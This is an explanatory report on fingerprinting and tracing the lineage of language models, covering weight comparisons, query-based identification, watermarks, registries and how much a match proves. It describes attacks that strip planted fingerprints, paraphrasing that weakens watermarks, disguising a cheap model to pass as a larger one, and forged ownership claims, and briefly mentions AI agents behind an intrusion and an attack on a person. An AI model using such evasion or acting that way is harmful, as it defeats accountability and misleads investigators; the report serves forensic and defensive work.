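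*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026) infers which model was made from which using the probabilities that models assign to chosen texts. A model predicts its own training examples unusually well, and its children partly inherit this. If one model fits a set of legal examples unusually well, and another fits both those and a set of medical examples, the second is more likely to be the child, because a parent can't inherit anything from its child's later training. The paper tested the approach on 25 family trees, and one version reconstructed them better than any other method in the comparison. Investigators can use the approach without the weights, but they need exact probabilities, which a company selling access to a model may not provide.

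Telling apart models made from the same base is even harder. Hermes-3 and Aloe are fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B made for different purposes, yet He and colleagues' method gives them a similarity of 0.9999. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which also uses singular values, reports scores of about 0.997 to 1.000 for a series of related Qwen models.

SELF has the same limitation in a case that matters for safety. Qwen2.5-7B's chat version and an "abliterated" version, which no longer refuses harmful requests, are both 0.6330 from the base model. Removing the refusals evidently didn't change the query and key matrices, which are the only weights SELF examines.

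A few methods can distinguish particular kinds of related models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes one that could help with the abliterated model. As *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, this fingerprint is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Tampering with a model's safety training changes that difference, so the fingerprint can show both that a model was tampered with and which family it belongs to.

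*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) covers models that handle both images and text. Many of these share a language model, so the older tests confuse them. Comparing how attention moves between words and parts of an image distinguishes them more reliably. This works because the models learned to handle images differently, so it might not help distinguish two text-only fine-tunes.

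If investigators have a copy of every candidate model, they may not need a fingerprint to distinguish between models fine-tuned from the same base. Suppose the software firm kept versions 11 and 12 of its fine-tune. Comparing hashes would show whether the hosting company's file was identical to either version. If somebody had altered the file slightly, investigators could subtract the lab's weights from all three models and see which version's changes the file shared. Investigators therefore need the firm's archive to identify the version, though published weights may be enough to identify the lab.

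### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a fingerprint led to a public accusation against the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei had published the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June. Four days later, an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub that linked Pangu to Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. Zhang (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

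*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This gave a sequence of numbers for each model, and the sequences for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927. The paper also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers. It concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had built a larger model out of Qwen's layers and then trained it further.

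Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied this the next day. The lab said that Pangu was not made by further training another manufacturer's model and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

The correlation justified a closer look, but it wasn't strong proof of copying. A standard deviation reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number, which unrelated matrices can share. Models with similar designs may also show similar trends from the first layer to the last. The paper compared Qwen2.5-14B with another Qwen model to show how much feed-forward layers normally differ, but one pair is weak evidence that a coincidence is extremely unlikely.

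The paper also argues that even Pangu's reported 13 trillion tokens of training could not erase the fingerprint. This assumes that Pangu was made from Qwen, which is what the paper needed to prove. If Huawei started from random weights, there was no Qwen fingerprint to erase.

Other evidence was suggestive. Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. That could explain the notice, since a company can reuse another's code without reusing its weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee's claim that Pangu reused parts of Qwen. The employee might know things that comparing weights could not show, but the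 claim would still need support from training records.

The exchange did not settle whether any of Pangu's weights came from Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so anyone can try a more demanding comparison, such as Zhu and colleagues' second test. A clear match between individual hidden units would be much harder to explain as coincidence than a correlation between standard deviations. Finding no match would be less informative, because 13 trillion tokens of further training, about 19 times as much as Llemma had, might have erased it.

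Huawei could provide better evidence by letting an independent examiner see copies of the weights saved early in training. A model that started from random weights would have produced nonsense at first, while one built from Qwen would probably have been fairly competent from the beginning. If Huawei did use Qwen's weights, whether that was wrong would depend on Alibaba's licence and on what Huawei had told the public.

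## Can a model be identified from its answers alone?

Investigators often can't get a copy of the weights. A lab that sells access to a private model, for example, would probably refuse to hand them over. If the service is still running, investigators can at least send it prompts. They had only the agent's commands after the Hugging Face intrusion, and only the agent's blog post after the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

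A live service gives much better evidence, because investigators can choose questions that models answer differently and ask them as often as they like.

### Questions that separate models

Models often give the wrong answer when asked "What model are you?" In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that SOLAR-10.7B claimed to be GPT-3 and that Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, named DeepMind as its developer. This usually happens because developers train models on text that other models wrote. Only one model they tried, an early one from Mistral, gave its exact version. A deployer can also put any name in the system prompt.

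A wrong answer can help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues built their tool, LLMmap, on this idea, which they took from programs that recognise a computer's operating system by its replies to unusual network messages. They looked for questions whose answers differ between models but stay much the same for one model under any configuration. They selected eight that worked well together from about 50 candidates. They drew on question types including "Who created you?", requests for something harmful (models word their refusals differently), questions such as "Is climate change real?", and sentences that mix languages.

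LLMmap converts each of eight question-and-answer pairs into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A small neural network then combines the lists into one signature of 384 numbers, and the tool searches its database for the closest signature. Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on 42 models, running each under 75 configurations with different system prompts, sampling settings and templates for retrieved documents. They tested it on configurations it had not been trained on.

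A version of the tool that chooses from a fixed list identified the right model 95.3% of the time. Three questions were enough for about 90% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because the tool confused it with close relatives such as Smaug, another company's fine-tune of it. This kind of mistake matters in a trace because it points to the right base model but the wrong company.

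The database version can also take in new models without retraining. It recognised models added this way 81.2% of the time. A separate check for whether a model is in the database was right in just over 82% of cases.

An operator can interfere with the test. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the answers to two of the most useful kinds of question, accuracy fell by more than half, but asking other kinds of question reversed most of the loss. They also identified models fairly well from the answers to 30 ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, which an operator could hardly block without making the chatbot useless.

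LLMmap is less reliable at finding a fine-tuned model's parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran it on 22 models and ranked the possible parents of each. The correct parent came first for five models and in the top three for 11.

### Questions that fit the service

LLMmap asks every chatbot the same fixed questions, and some chatbots may refuse to answer them because they are off-topic. A pharmacy's chatbot, for example, may refuse to discuss climate change, which leaves LLMmap with no answer to compare. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested the questions against a filter that blocks off-topic requests to 18 kinds of assistant. The filter rejected LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 combinations of question and assistant, but rejected only 3 of 54 questions that Li and colleagues had generated for specific assistants.

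Their method, AdaptPrint, starts by having another model write a question in the service's own field. For the pharmacy, it might ask how to decide what to do after missing a weekly dose. A good question leads to one line of reasoning, so that the model won't answer completely differently each time, but leaves room for differences in wording. Investigators then compare the service with each model on a list of candidates in three ways:

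1. They put the same question to every candidate.
2. They cut the service's answer at three points, ask each candidate to continue from there, and compare the results with what the service actually wrote. The two best matches count.
3. They ask the service a follow-up question, then put it to the candidates along with the first exchange.

The second and third comparisons rely on a model generally assigning a higher probability to its own wording than other models do. A long stretch of the service's answer also gives the candidates much more context than a short question would, which reduces the influence of the hidden system prompt.

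AdaptPrint scores each pair of answers for similar meaning and for shared phrases. The phrase score is the number of short word sequences that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers contain 120 different sequences between them and share 30, the score is 0.25. The candidate with the highest total is the match.

Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on 12 models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models to choose from. With three starting questions, it ranked the right model first in 80.6% of cases and among the top three in 90.3%. With one question, it was right 56% to 66% of the time. Each starting question takes two queries to the service and five to each candidate, so a full test with three questions takes six queries to the service and 405 to the candidates. The average cost was about $0.044.

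LLMmap got 36.6% in the same test, where its reference answers came from a single general system prompt. With references from many prompts and only 12 candidates, it reached 57.4%, against 87.0% for AdaptPrint. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor, so these figures may somewhat understate LLMmap's accuracy. But the service's prompts were often long and detailed, as real ones are, and the drop from 95.3% is large enough to suggest that laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in an investigation.

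AdaptPrint reports that the model is none of the candidates if the best candidate's score is only slightly above the runner-up's. Requiring a wider gap rejects more unknown models but also discards more correct identifications, so investigators have to decide whether a false match or a missed one is worse.

AdaptPrint also traced fine-tunes to their base model in 8 of 12 cases. Those cases were two fine-tunes of one Llama model, each run with six sampling settings, so they are weaker evidence than 12 separate fine-tunes would be. In the methotrexate case, tracing the model to its base would identify the lab but not the software firm, unless the firm's own fine-tune was on the list. AdaptPrint also assumes that one model gives all the answers. If a service sends different questions to different models, the combined answers may match no model on the list.

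### Testing for descent from one model

Investigators who suspect that a service runs a version of a particular base model can give the service and the base model the same questions, but similar answers are weak evidence. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tune.

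*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models by how their answers change when a question is altered. The researchers take four programming questions and make four copies of each, swapping neighbouring letters in five words per copy. They then collect ten answers to each of the 20 versions from each model, or 200 answers per model. A text encoder turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the ten vectors for each version reduces the effect of chance.

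For each damaged question, the method subtracts the average answer to the original question from the average answer to the damaged one. It scales the difference to length 1, which gives 16 changes for the suspected parent S and 16 for the target T. If rᵢ is a model's change for damaged question i, and r̄ is the average of its 16 changes, the score is

τ = (1/16) Σ (rᵢˢ − r̄ˢ) · (rᵢᵀ − r̄ᵀ)

The dot denotes the same product used in the cosine similarity of two models' weights. Subtracting r̄ removes whatever a model does in response to every damaged question, such as asking what the user meant. The score is high if the two models then react similarly to the same damage. When Han and colleagues shuffled one model's changes, so that the method compared reactions to different damage, its performance fell to chance.

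SetPrint was tested with 13 possible parents and 149 target models. A randomly chosen descendant scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model about 78% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, SetPrint detected 40.3% of descendants. On the same benchmark, REEF, which needs white-box access because it compares activations, detected 63.4%, and LLMmap detected 25.3%.

Among the compared methods that need only answers and no training, SetPrint performed best, but at that threshold it still misses six descendants in ten. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Investigators need access to each suspected parent, but not a list of candidates. A target from an unknown family should score low against every parent they try.

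A simpler test uses the number of tokens a service reports for each prompt, usually for billing. Models in one family tend to split text into tokens in the same way, so matching counts may suggest that two models are related. But unrelated models can also share the software that splits the text, so their counts can match too. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried the test on new examples, after it had made no errors on the examples used to develop it. It produced usable measurements for only half of the new examples, and among those it detected only half of the related pairs.

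Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights to the student, so detecting it requires a different test. For models that handle images and text, Huang and colleagues propose measuring the probability that the suspected teacher assigns to the student's answers. Any competent model would assign a high probability to the answer to an easy question, so the test also uses unrelated reference models and looks for answers that only the teacher rates as highly probable.

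### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test relies on the order of a model's training data rather than on resemblance between answers. Developers normally shuffle the data, and models retain examples from late in training slightly better than those from early on. A model therefore carries a faint record of its random training order. Fine-tunes inherit that record, but there is no reason for a separately trained model to have it, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

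The developer takes a sample of its training examples and finds out how probable the suspect model considers each one. If xᵢ is an example, tᵢ its place in the training order and P the probability the suspect assigns, the test calculates the rank correlation

ρ = corr(rank of log P(xᵢ), rank of tᵢ)

Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict. Comparing the suspect model's probabilities with an unrelated model's removes much of this variation and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

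The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become convincing with enough examples. For n examples, the test converts ρ into a p-value using

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose ρ is 0.01. With 10,000 examples, t is about 1, and an unrelated model would do at least as well about 16% of the time. With a million examples, t is about 10, and that probability falls below one in 10²².

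Kuditipudi and colleagues tested this on more than 40 fine-tunes of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict text, so using fine-tuning to hide a model's origin may also remove most of its usefulness.

The test needs the model's exact probabilities, or enough single-word predictions to estimate them. It also requires far more querying than LLMmap. The experiments used about 100,000 tokens for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. An investigator also needs the right parent model's training order, which most developers keep private. The method can't search for an unknown parent.

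### When only the text survives

If investigators can no longer query the system, they have to rely on the style of its answers. Models tend to repeat certain wording, and a classifier can learn these patterns from samples.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built ATLAS, a classifier for five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained a small add-on to the same open model for each family, so that each version of the model predicts its family's text well. To attribute a new text, ATLAS checks the probability each version assigns to each token and gives that version's family a score between 0 and 1 for the token.

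Suppose a word has a probability of 2% under version A, 1% under B and 0.5% under C. In the simplest form of the calculation, A scores 1 because no other version gives the word a higher probability. B scores 1/2 because the word is twice as probable under A. C scores 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 because the word is four times as probable under A and twice as probable under B. The method picks the family with the highest average score over the whole text. No word can lower a family's total by more than one point, so a single strange word can't decide the result.

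The texts were 90 to 220 words long. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

| What was new to the classifier | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the text itself | 99.7% |
| The kind of writing and the instructions | 98.0% |
| The model version | 84.3% |
| All of these | 74.3% |

An investigator's case will usually match one of the last two rows, because developers release new versions every few months and a classifier trained before a release has to recognise a model that was not in its training data. At 74.3% accuracy, about one inquiry in four would go to the wrong developer. Collecting more texts from the same agent would help if the mistakes were random, but if a new version writes like a competitor's model, the classifier would probably keep attributing it to the wrong developer.

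Longer texts don't solve the problem either. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected books averaging 49,000 words from ten leading models. Existing methods performed up to 70% worse when the author was a model they had not been trained on.

Short texts are probably harder to trace to a model. The chatbot's answer about methotrexate was a few lines long, well below the 90 words at which Ko and colleagues started testing. It also came from a fine-tuned model, and training on pharmacists' replies would have changed the model's style.

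The effect of rewriting depends on who does it. On a second benchmark, of news articles by seven open models, ATLAS was right 98.8% of the time after each model had rewritten its own text. When the models revised and continued text written by people, accuracy fell to 41.9%, which was still the best result of the ten methods compared. Someone who wants to hide a source can therefore edit the text or have an unrelated model paraphrase it. Changing the language may also interfere, since *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) points to evidence that attribution doesn't always transfer reliably between languages.

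A more troubling error can arise when the real source isn't among the candidates. Ko and colleagues also trained a version of ATLAS on only GPT, Claude and Gemini, to identify a model's "teacher", the model whose outputs a developer had used for distillation. It was right for all six models whose teacher was known. They then applied it to models with no publicly established teacher. It classified 85.2% of the texts by Kimi-K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as most similar to Claude's, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro as most similar to GPT's.

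Whatever the reason for the resemblance, an investigator using that version to trace a scam message written by Kimi would probably contact Anthropic. A built-in check sets aside texts that don't fit any of the three families well, but it set aside at most 0.4% of the texts from these models. It worked much better on two models with no reported connection to the three families, setting aside 68.2% and 74.6% of their texts.

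In a case of intrusion or malware, the surviving evidence may be code. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a classifier that distinguished closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy. Its benchmark contains 32,000 AI-written programs. An investigator can therefore identify a model's version from code, not just its family, at least when the classifier has been trained on samples from every candidate. *AICD Bench* (2026) classifies code by model family instead, on the grounds that naming individual models becomes impractical as their number grows. A family is often enough to find the developer, but if the registry lists each version separately, the investigator would still have dozens of entries to choose from.

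Kuditipudi and colleagues adapted their training-order test to this situation too. One form searches the text for word sequences from the training data and checks whether more of them come from late in training. It needs several hundred thousand tokens, so it might be usable for studying a large network of automated accounts but not a single blog post.

The other form of the test needs far less text. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, which produces close copies of the model. Text from the original should be slightly more probable under the original than under the copies. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents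 as it originally trained on. The test could therefore link a text to an unaltered open model, but it might fail if the model had been heavily fine-tuned.

### Secret questions with planned answers

A developer can make identification easier by planting a mark before release.

Xu and colleagues' *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. The developer can later send the prompt to a service suspected of running the model and check for that reply. Ordinary users are very unlikely to type the prompt, so the training hardly affects normal use.

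A planted mark can still be convincing after fine-tuning has erased much of it. Suppose a developer plants ten pairs of prompts and replies, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each planned reply by accident. Fine-tuning then erases five of the pairs, but the service still gives the other five replies. An unrelated model would have only about a one in 40 million chance of giving at least five.

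Each test also exposes its prompts, because the service's operator can read them in the log and block them. Nasery and colleagues' *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by planting many more pairs. The method put 24,576 of them into an 8-billion-weight Llama model without noticeably reducing its abilities, so the developer could use a few and keep the rest secret. To make a reply last, the method chooses one that the model already gives a fair probability but wouldn't normally produce, because this distorts the model less than forcing it to produce nonsense.

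Fine-tuning is a milder threat to these marks than merging. Xu and colleagues found that theirs resisted fine-tuning that changes only a small share of the weights, and many of Nasery and colleagues' pairs survived further training on ordinary instructions. Merging can weaken the marks because it averages the model's weights with those of a model that never learned the pairs. Yamabe and colleagues' *MergePrint* (2025) tries to prevent this by planting the mark in a simulated merged model, so that the developer can check that it survives before releasing the model.

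A planted pair can identify a version more precisely than most of the tests above, provided the developer uses different pairs for each version. But the investigator has to be able to send the secret prompt to the service, so the method doesn't help someone who has only a blog post.

### Watermarks in the text itself

A statistical watermark is in the text itself, so it can help identify a model even when the service is no longer available. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known design. Before the model chooses each token, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

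If the green part is a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains g green ones, the test calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the amount by which chance normally makes the count vary. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 130 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, so

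z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 cases. A 40-token answer with the same share of green tokens (26 of 40) would have a z-score of only 1.9, which text without the watermark reaches about once in 35 cases. The watermark may be just as strong in the chatbot's short answer, but 40 tokens are too few for us to be sure it is there.

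Paraphrasing has a similar effect because it replaces green tokens and changes which later tokens count as green. If it reduces the count in the longer text from 130 to 115, z falls to 2.1, which occurs by chance about once in 59 cases.

In this design, the software that runs the model adds the watermark, so fine-tuning or merging the model doesn't remove it as long as the developer runs the altered model and keeps that software switched on. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them without the software and get answers with no watermark, even without fine-tuning the model.

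Developers can instead train a model to produce watermarked text by itself. Anyone who copies the weights then copies the watermark too, but Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys it. Merging with an unmarked model would presumably weaken it as well. Watermarks can also spread through distillation. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which a new model picked up a watermark from the marked text it trained on. The test would then detect a watermark in text that the original developer's model never produced.

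### What a registry would need

None of the registries in force or proposed has a standard field for reference answers, continued model access or secret keys. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a shared database of signatures that users can extend, like the one the network scanner Nmap uses. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose part of their training order to independent testers. The rest of the table is an inference about registry design, based on what the methods need.

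| Method | What a registry would hold or guarantee | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Each version's answers to fixed questions | Operators can learn the questions and block them |
| AdaptPrint | Working access to every candidate version | Developers retire old versions |
| SetPrint | Answers to fixed questions and their damaged copies, or access to the parent | It misses many descendants |
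| Training-order test | The order of some training examples | Developers guard their data |
| Text classifiers | Sample texts from each version | They often fail on new versions |
| Planted pairs | Secret prompts and replies, or a way to test them | Each use exposes some of them |
| Text watermarks | The key, or a detection service | The weights can run without the watermark |

Reference answers would be the easiest to collect. Eight answers from each of 75 configurations would total 390,000 characters, about the length of a novel, if each were cut to the 650 characters that LLMmap uses. A registry should keep the answers as well as the signatures, because a better tool could reuse the answers but might not be able to use an old tool's signatures.

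Chinese officials may be best placed to start, since they already have test accounts. An official already testing a service could ask it eight more questions and save the replies. Repeating this for every update would take more effort, but otherwise the record would soon describe a model that nobody runs. The registry would also have to cover small models. If it kept answers only for the largest model in each family, as McKernon and colleagues' approach to full entries would suggest, the answers from a chatbot running a smaller model might match another developer's entry better than the entry for its own family.

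AdaptPrint writes its questions after the investigation starts, so it can't use stored answers and needs candidate models that can still be run. A registry could require developers to keep each retired version available to investigators for, say, three years. If developers ran these versions on their own machines, officials wouldn't have to store valuable weights, but investigators would need some assurance that they were questioning the version they had asked for.

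It would be safer for developers to keep their secret keys and answer queries from investigators than to give the keys to the registry. A thief who stole the keys could find and block the planted prompts, or write text that appears to carry another company's watermark. The registry would hold only a hash of each list of secret pairs, which would prove that the developer had chosen the pairs before the incident.

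The order of the training data could also help officials check what developers put in a registry. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. When Kuditipudi and colleagues ran their test on the model, the results strongly suggested that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

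## How much does a fingerprint match prove?

The probability that an accusation is right can be much lower than a method's accuracy on a benchmark. A quarter of the pairs in He and colleagues' larger benchmark were related, but an investigator who compares a chatbot's model with everything on a download site is looking for one relative among a huge number of unrelated models, so even a very low false positive rate produces many false matches.

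### How the list of candidates changes the odds

Take an illustrative test that detects the true source 95% of the time and wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated models. Suppose that exactly one of n candidates is the source and that all are equally likely. On average the test gives 0.95 true matches and 0.001 × (n − 1) false ones, so the probability that a given match is right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.001 × (n − 1))

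| Candidates | Expected false matches | Probability that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 49% |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.05% |

Every row uses the same test, but a given match is almost certainly wrong with 2 million candidates and almost certainly right with 20. A match is right at least 95% of the time only if the list has about 50 candidates or fewer.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Each match multiplies the odds by 950 (95% divided by 0.1%), so two independent matches multiply them by about 900,000. With 2 million candidates, the chance that the matched model is the source is still only 31%. Two tests that both use singular values probably share some errors, which would make the true chance lower. Ordinary evidence may help more than a second test. If the software firm's licence already makes it 50% likely that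 its chatbot came from the lab's model, one match raises that to 99.9%.

All of this assumes that the source is on the list. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is instead an unlisted derivative of one of the 20 candidates, spread evenly among them, and that the test matches a derivative as readily as the model itself. Each candidate then has a 3% chance of being the source and a 2% chance of being the source's parent. After a match, the probability that the listed model itself is the source is

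(0.03 × 0.95) / (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 59%

The match still points to the right family 98% of the time. Unlisted models from other families would reduce the reliability of a match much less. If the 40% belonged to models unrelated to anything on the list, a match would be right about 97% of the time, because the test would rarely match them to anything.

A registry can therefore help investigators narrow down the possible sources, provided it includes the true source or its parent model. If it includes only the parent, investigators get a strong match to the parent and no sign that another company altered the model.

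Most published tests perform worse than the illustrative one. At a false positive rate of 1%, SELF, the singular-value test by Zhang, Xu and Zheng, detected 97.9% of related pairs, so a match among 20 candidates would be correct about 84% of the time. SetPrint, which needs only a model's answers, detected 40.3% of related pairs, which lowers that figure to 68%.

### Models altered to avoid a match

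Many published error rates come from models that nobody had tried to disguise. *Stemma* (2026), for instance, presents a black-box test of lineage but excludes providers that detect the test's questions or alter the answers.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten fingerprinting methods as a company might if it ran a copied model and wanted to hide the copying. They assumed that the company has the weights and knows how the fingerprinting method works, but doesn't know the secret prompts and has no other model of the same quality. Six of the ten methods rely on memorised replies to secret prompts. For eight methods, including Nasery's own method for planting thousands of prompt-reply pairs, none of the fingerprint prompts gave a match after the attack. For the other two, 94% and 65% of the prompts no longer gave a match.

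The attacks exploit design features that the methods share. A model is unusually confident about replies it has memorised, which helps its host spot them. Some methods also use prompts that look like gibberish, unlike anything a customer would type.

One defence is to accept a key word anywhere in the reply instead of requiring the exact opening. With Xu and colleagues' instructional fingerprints, this cut the success rate of the simplest attack from 80% to 38%, but a stronger attack raised it to 87.5%. When Nasery and colleagues interfered only with suspiciously confident replies, their attack succeeded every time and the model lost less than 5% of its usefulness. Training the model to be less confident doesn't solve the problem, because later fine-tuning then erases the fingerprint more easily.

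If a developer had planted 128 pairs, removal with a 94% success rate would still leave seven or eight working. Assuming, as before, that an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each planned reply by accident, it would give seven or more only about once in 3,000 cases. A 100% success rate would leave no working pairs to count.

Other defences have done better, at least in their designers' own tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its fingerprint survived every attack tried on three models, including paraphrasing the answers. Nasery and colleagues got their 65% result against a watermark of the same general kind, so a determined attacker may still weaken this one. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested an attacker who knew the whole method but not some of the test inputs. Fine-tuning pushed the similarity score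 on the known inputs towards −1, but the score on the private inputs stayed above the 0.5 needed for a match.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng fine-tuned Llama 2-7B to escape SELF. Its distance from the original stayed below 17, well inside the cut-off of 24, even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. A company could still avoid such a test by refusing to hand over its weights. It could also run several models together. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) found that this can suppress planted replies without reducing the combined system's performance.

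### Models altered to imitate another

Imitation is worse for a trace than evasion because it can lead investigators to a company that had nothing to do with the harm. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) examines how a commercial provider could charge for a large model but secretly run a smaller one, cheaply fine-tuned to answer like the large one. The tests used open models from three families, not live services. In them, the provider knew how the customer's check worked and what kind of questions it used, but not the exact questions.

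They tried the disguise on LLMmap, on a classifier trained on models' answers to general questions, and on a statistical test that compares two whole sets of answers. The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the large one, with the range across the three families.

| Test | Small model, undisguised | Small model, disguised | The real large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
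| Classifier | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Statistical test | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

In the Gemma family, LLMmap accepted the disguised model slightly more often than the real one (95% against 92%). A match would therefore not help a customer tell which of the two the provider was running. Liu and colleagues recommend counting every successful forgery as a false positive. By that measure, LLMmap's false positive rate for these disguises is 76% to 95%, which tests on undisguised models alone would not reveal.

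Disguising a small model as a large one from a different family was harder with LLMmap, which was fooled at most 6% of the time, but the classifier was fooled at least 95% of the time. Using several tests helps only partly, because Zhang, Li and Wang also built combined disguises. These fooled LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, the classifier 51% to 58%, and the statistical test 17% to 53%.

The paper proves that cheap fine-tuning can't make a small model copy a much larger one on every input, though it can make the small model imitate the larger one over a narrow range of questions or when the test is crude. This suggests asking more varied questions and comparing more of the answers. Customers could also test the model's abilities. The disguised Gemma model solved 8.7% of a set of school-level maths problems, against 49.6% for the model it was imitating. The gap was much smaller for Microsoft's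 Phi-3 models (78.0% against 85.5%), so a customer would need many problems to notice it.

In the methotrexate case, the hosting company could have billed the software firm for a large model while running a disguised small one. Investigators who relied on LLMmap might then blame the wrong model for the dose, and the hosting company, which swapped the models, would look like a neutral supplier.

### Accusers who cheat

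A dishonest accuser can produce a misleading fingerprint match. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined tests in which the accuser presents evidence, such as a fingerprint, that another company's model is a copy. The accuser can prepare inputs that make independently trained models look like copies too. Such false claims succeeded against every scheme of the general type the paper analysed, including on Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

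*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods. An accuser could choose misleading inputs that made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as genuine copies did. The accuser registers these inputs before making the claim, so a hash of them in a registry would prove that the accuser chose them early, but not that the choice was honest.

HuRef compares weights, but its score also depends on a sample of input tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for tokens that would make Llama 2-7B look related to Qwen1.5-7B, an independent model. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed. With REEF, an accuser may not need to search, because REEF's scores for unrelated models vary so much between ready-made question sets.

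*FIT-Print* proposes fingerprints aimed at a specific target as a defence against false claims. Zhang, Xu and Zheng think this makes false claims harder but doesn't rule them out. Their own method uses only the model's weights, so the accuser has no inputs to choose. They also tried to forge a match by fine-tuning Llama 2-7B to resemble Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting model was still at a distance of 52.7 from Qwen and only 6.1 from Llama, and it had become nearly useless at predicting text.

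When investigators can't get a suspect model's weights, someone other than the accuser should choose the questions and also put them to several unrelated models. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may answer a question identically because they share public knowledge, so matching answers don't always mean that one model was derived from another.

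### Resemblance without shared weights

Distillation makes a match ambiguous even when everyone is honest. The student model can pick up its teacher's wording, preferences and mistakes without inheriting any of its weights. A test based on answers may therefore point to the teacher, while a test for shared weights points to the model whose weights the student started from.

Huang and colleagues trained 64 distilled models, one for each combination of four teachers, four students and four datasets. All the models handle both images and text. Seven existing fingerprinting methods did no better than chance at detecting the link between student and teacher. The researchers' own test, which measures the probability the suspected teacher assigns to the student's answers, scored a model distilled from that teacher higher than an unrelated model about 85% of the time.

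At a false positive rate of 1%, though, it detected only 33% of students. Detection fell to 18.5% when the suspect model ran with retrieved documents, 12% with changed system prompts and 10% with changed sampling settings. If 20 teachers were equally likely to be the source, a match would be right about 63% of the time in the original conditions and 35% with changed sampling settings. A full test costs only about $0.57.

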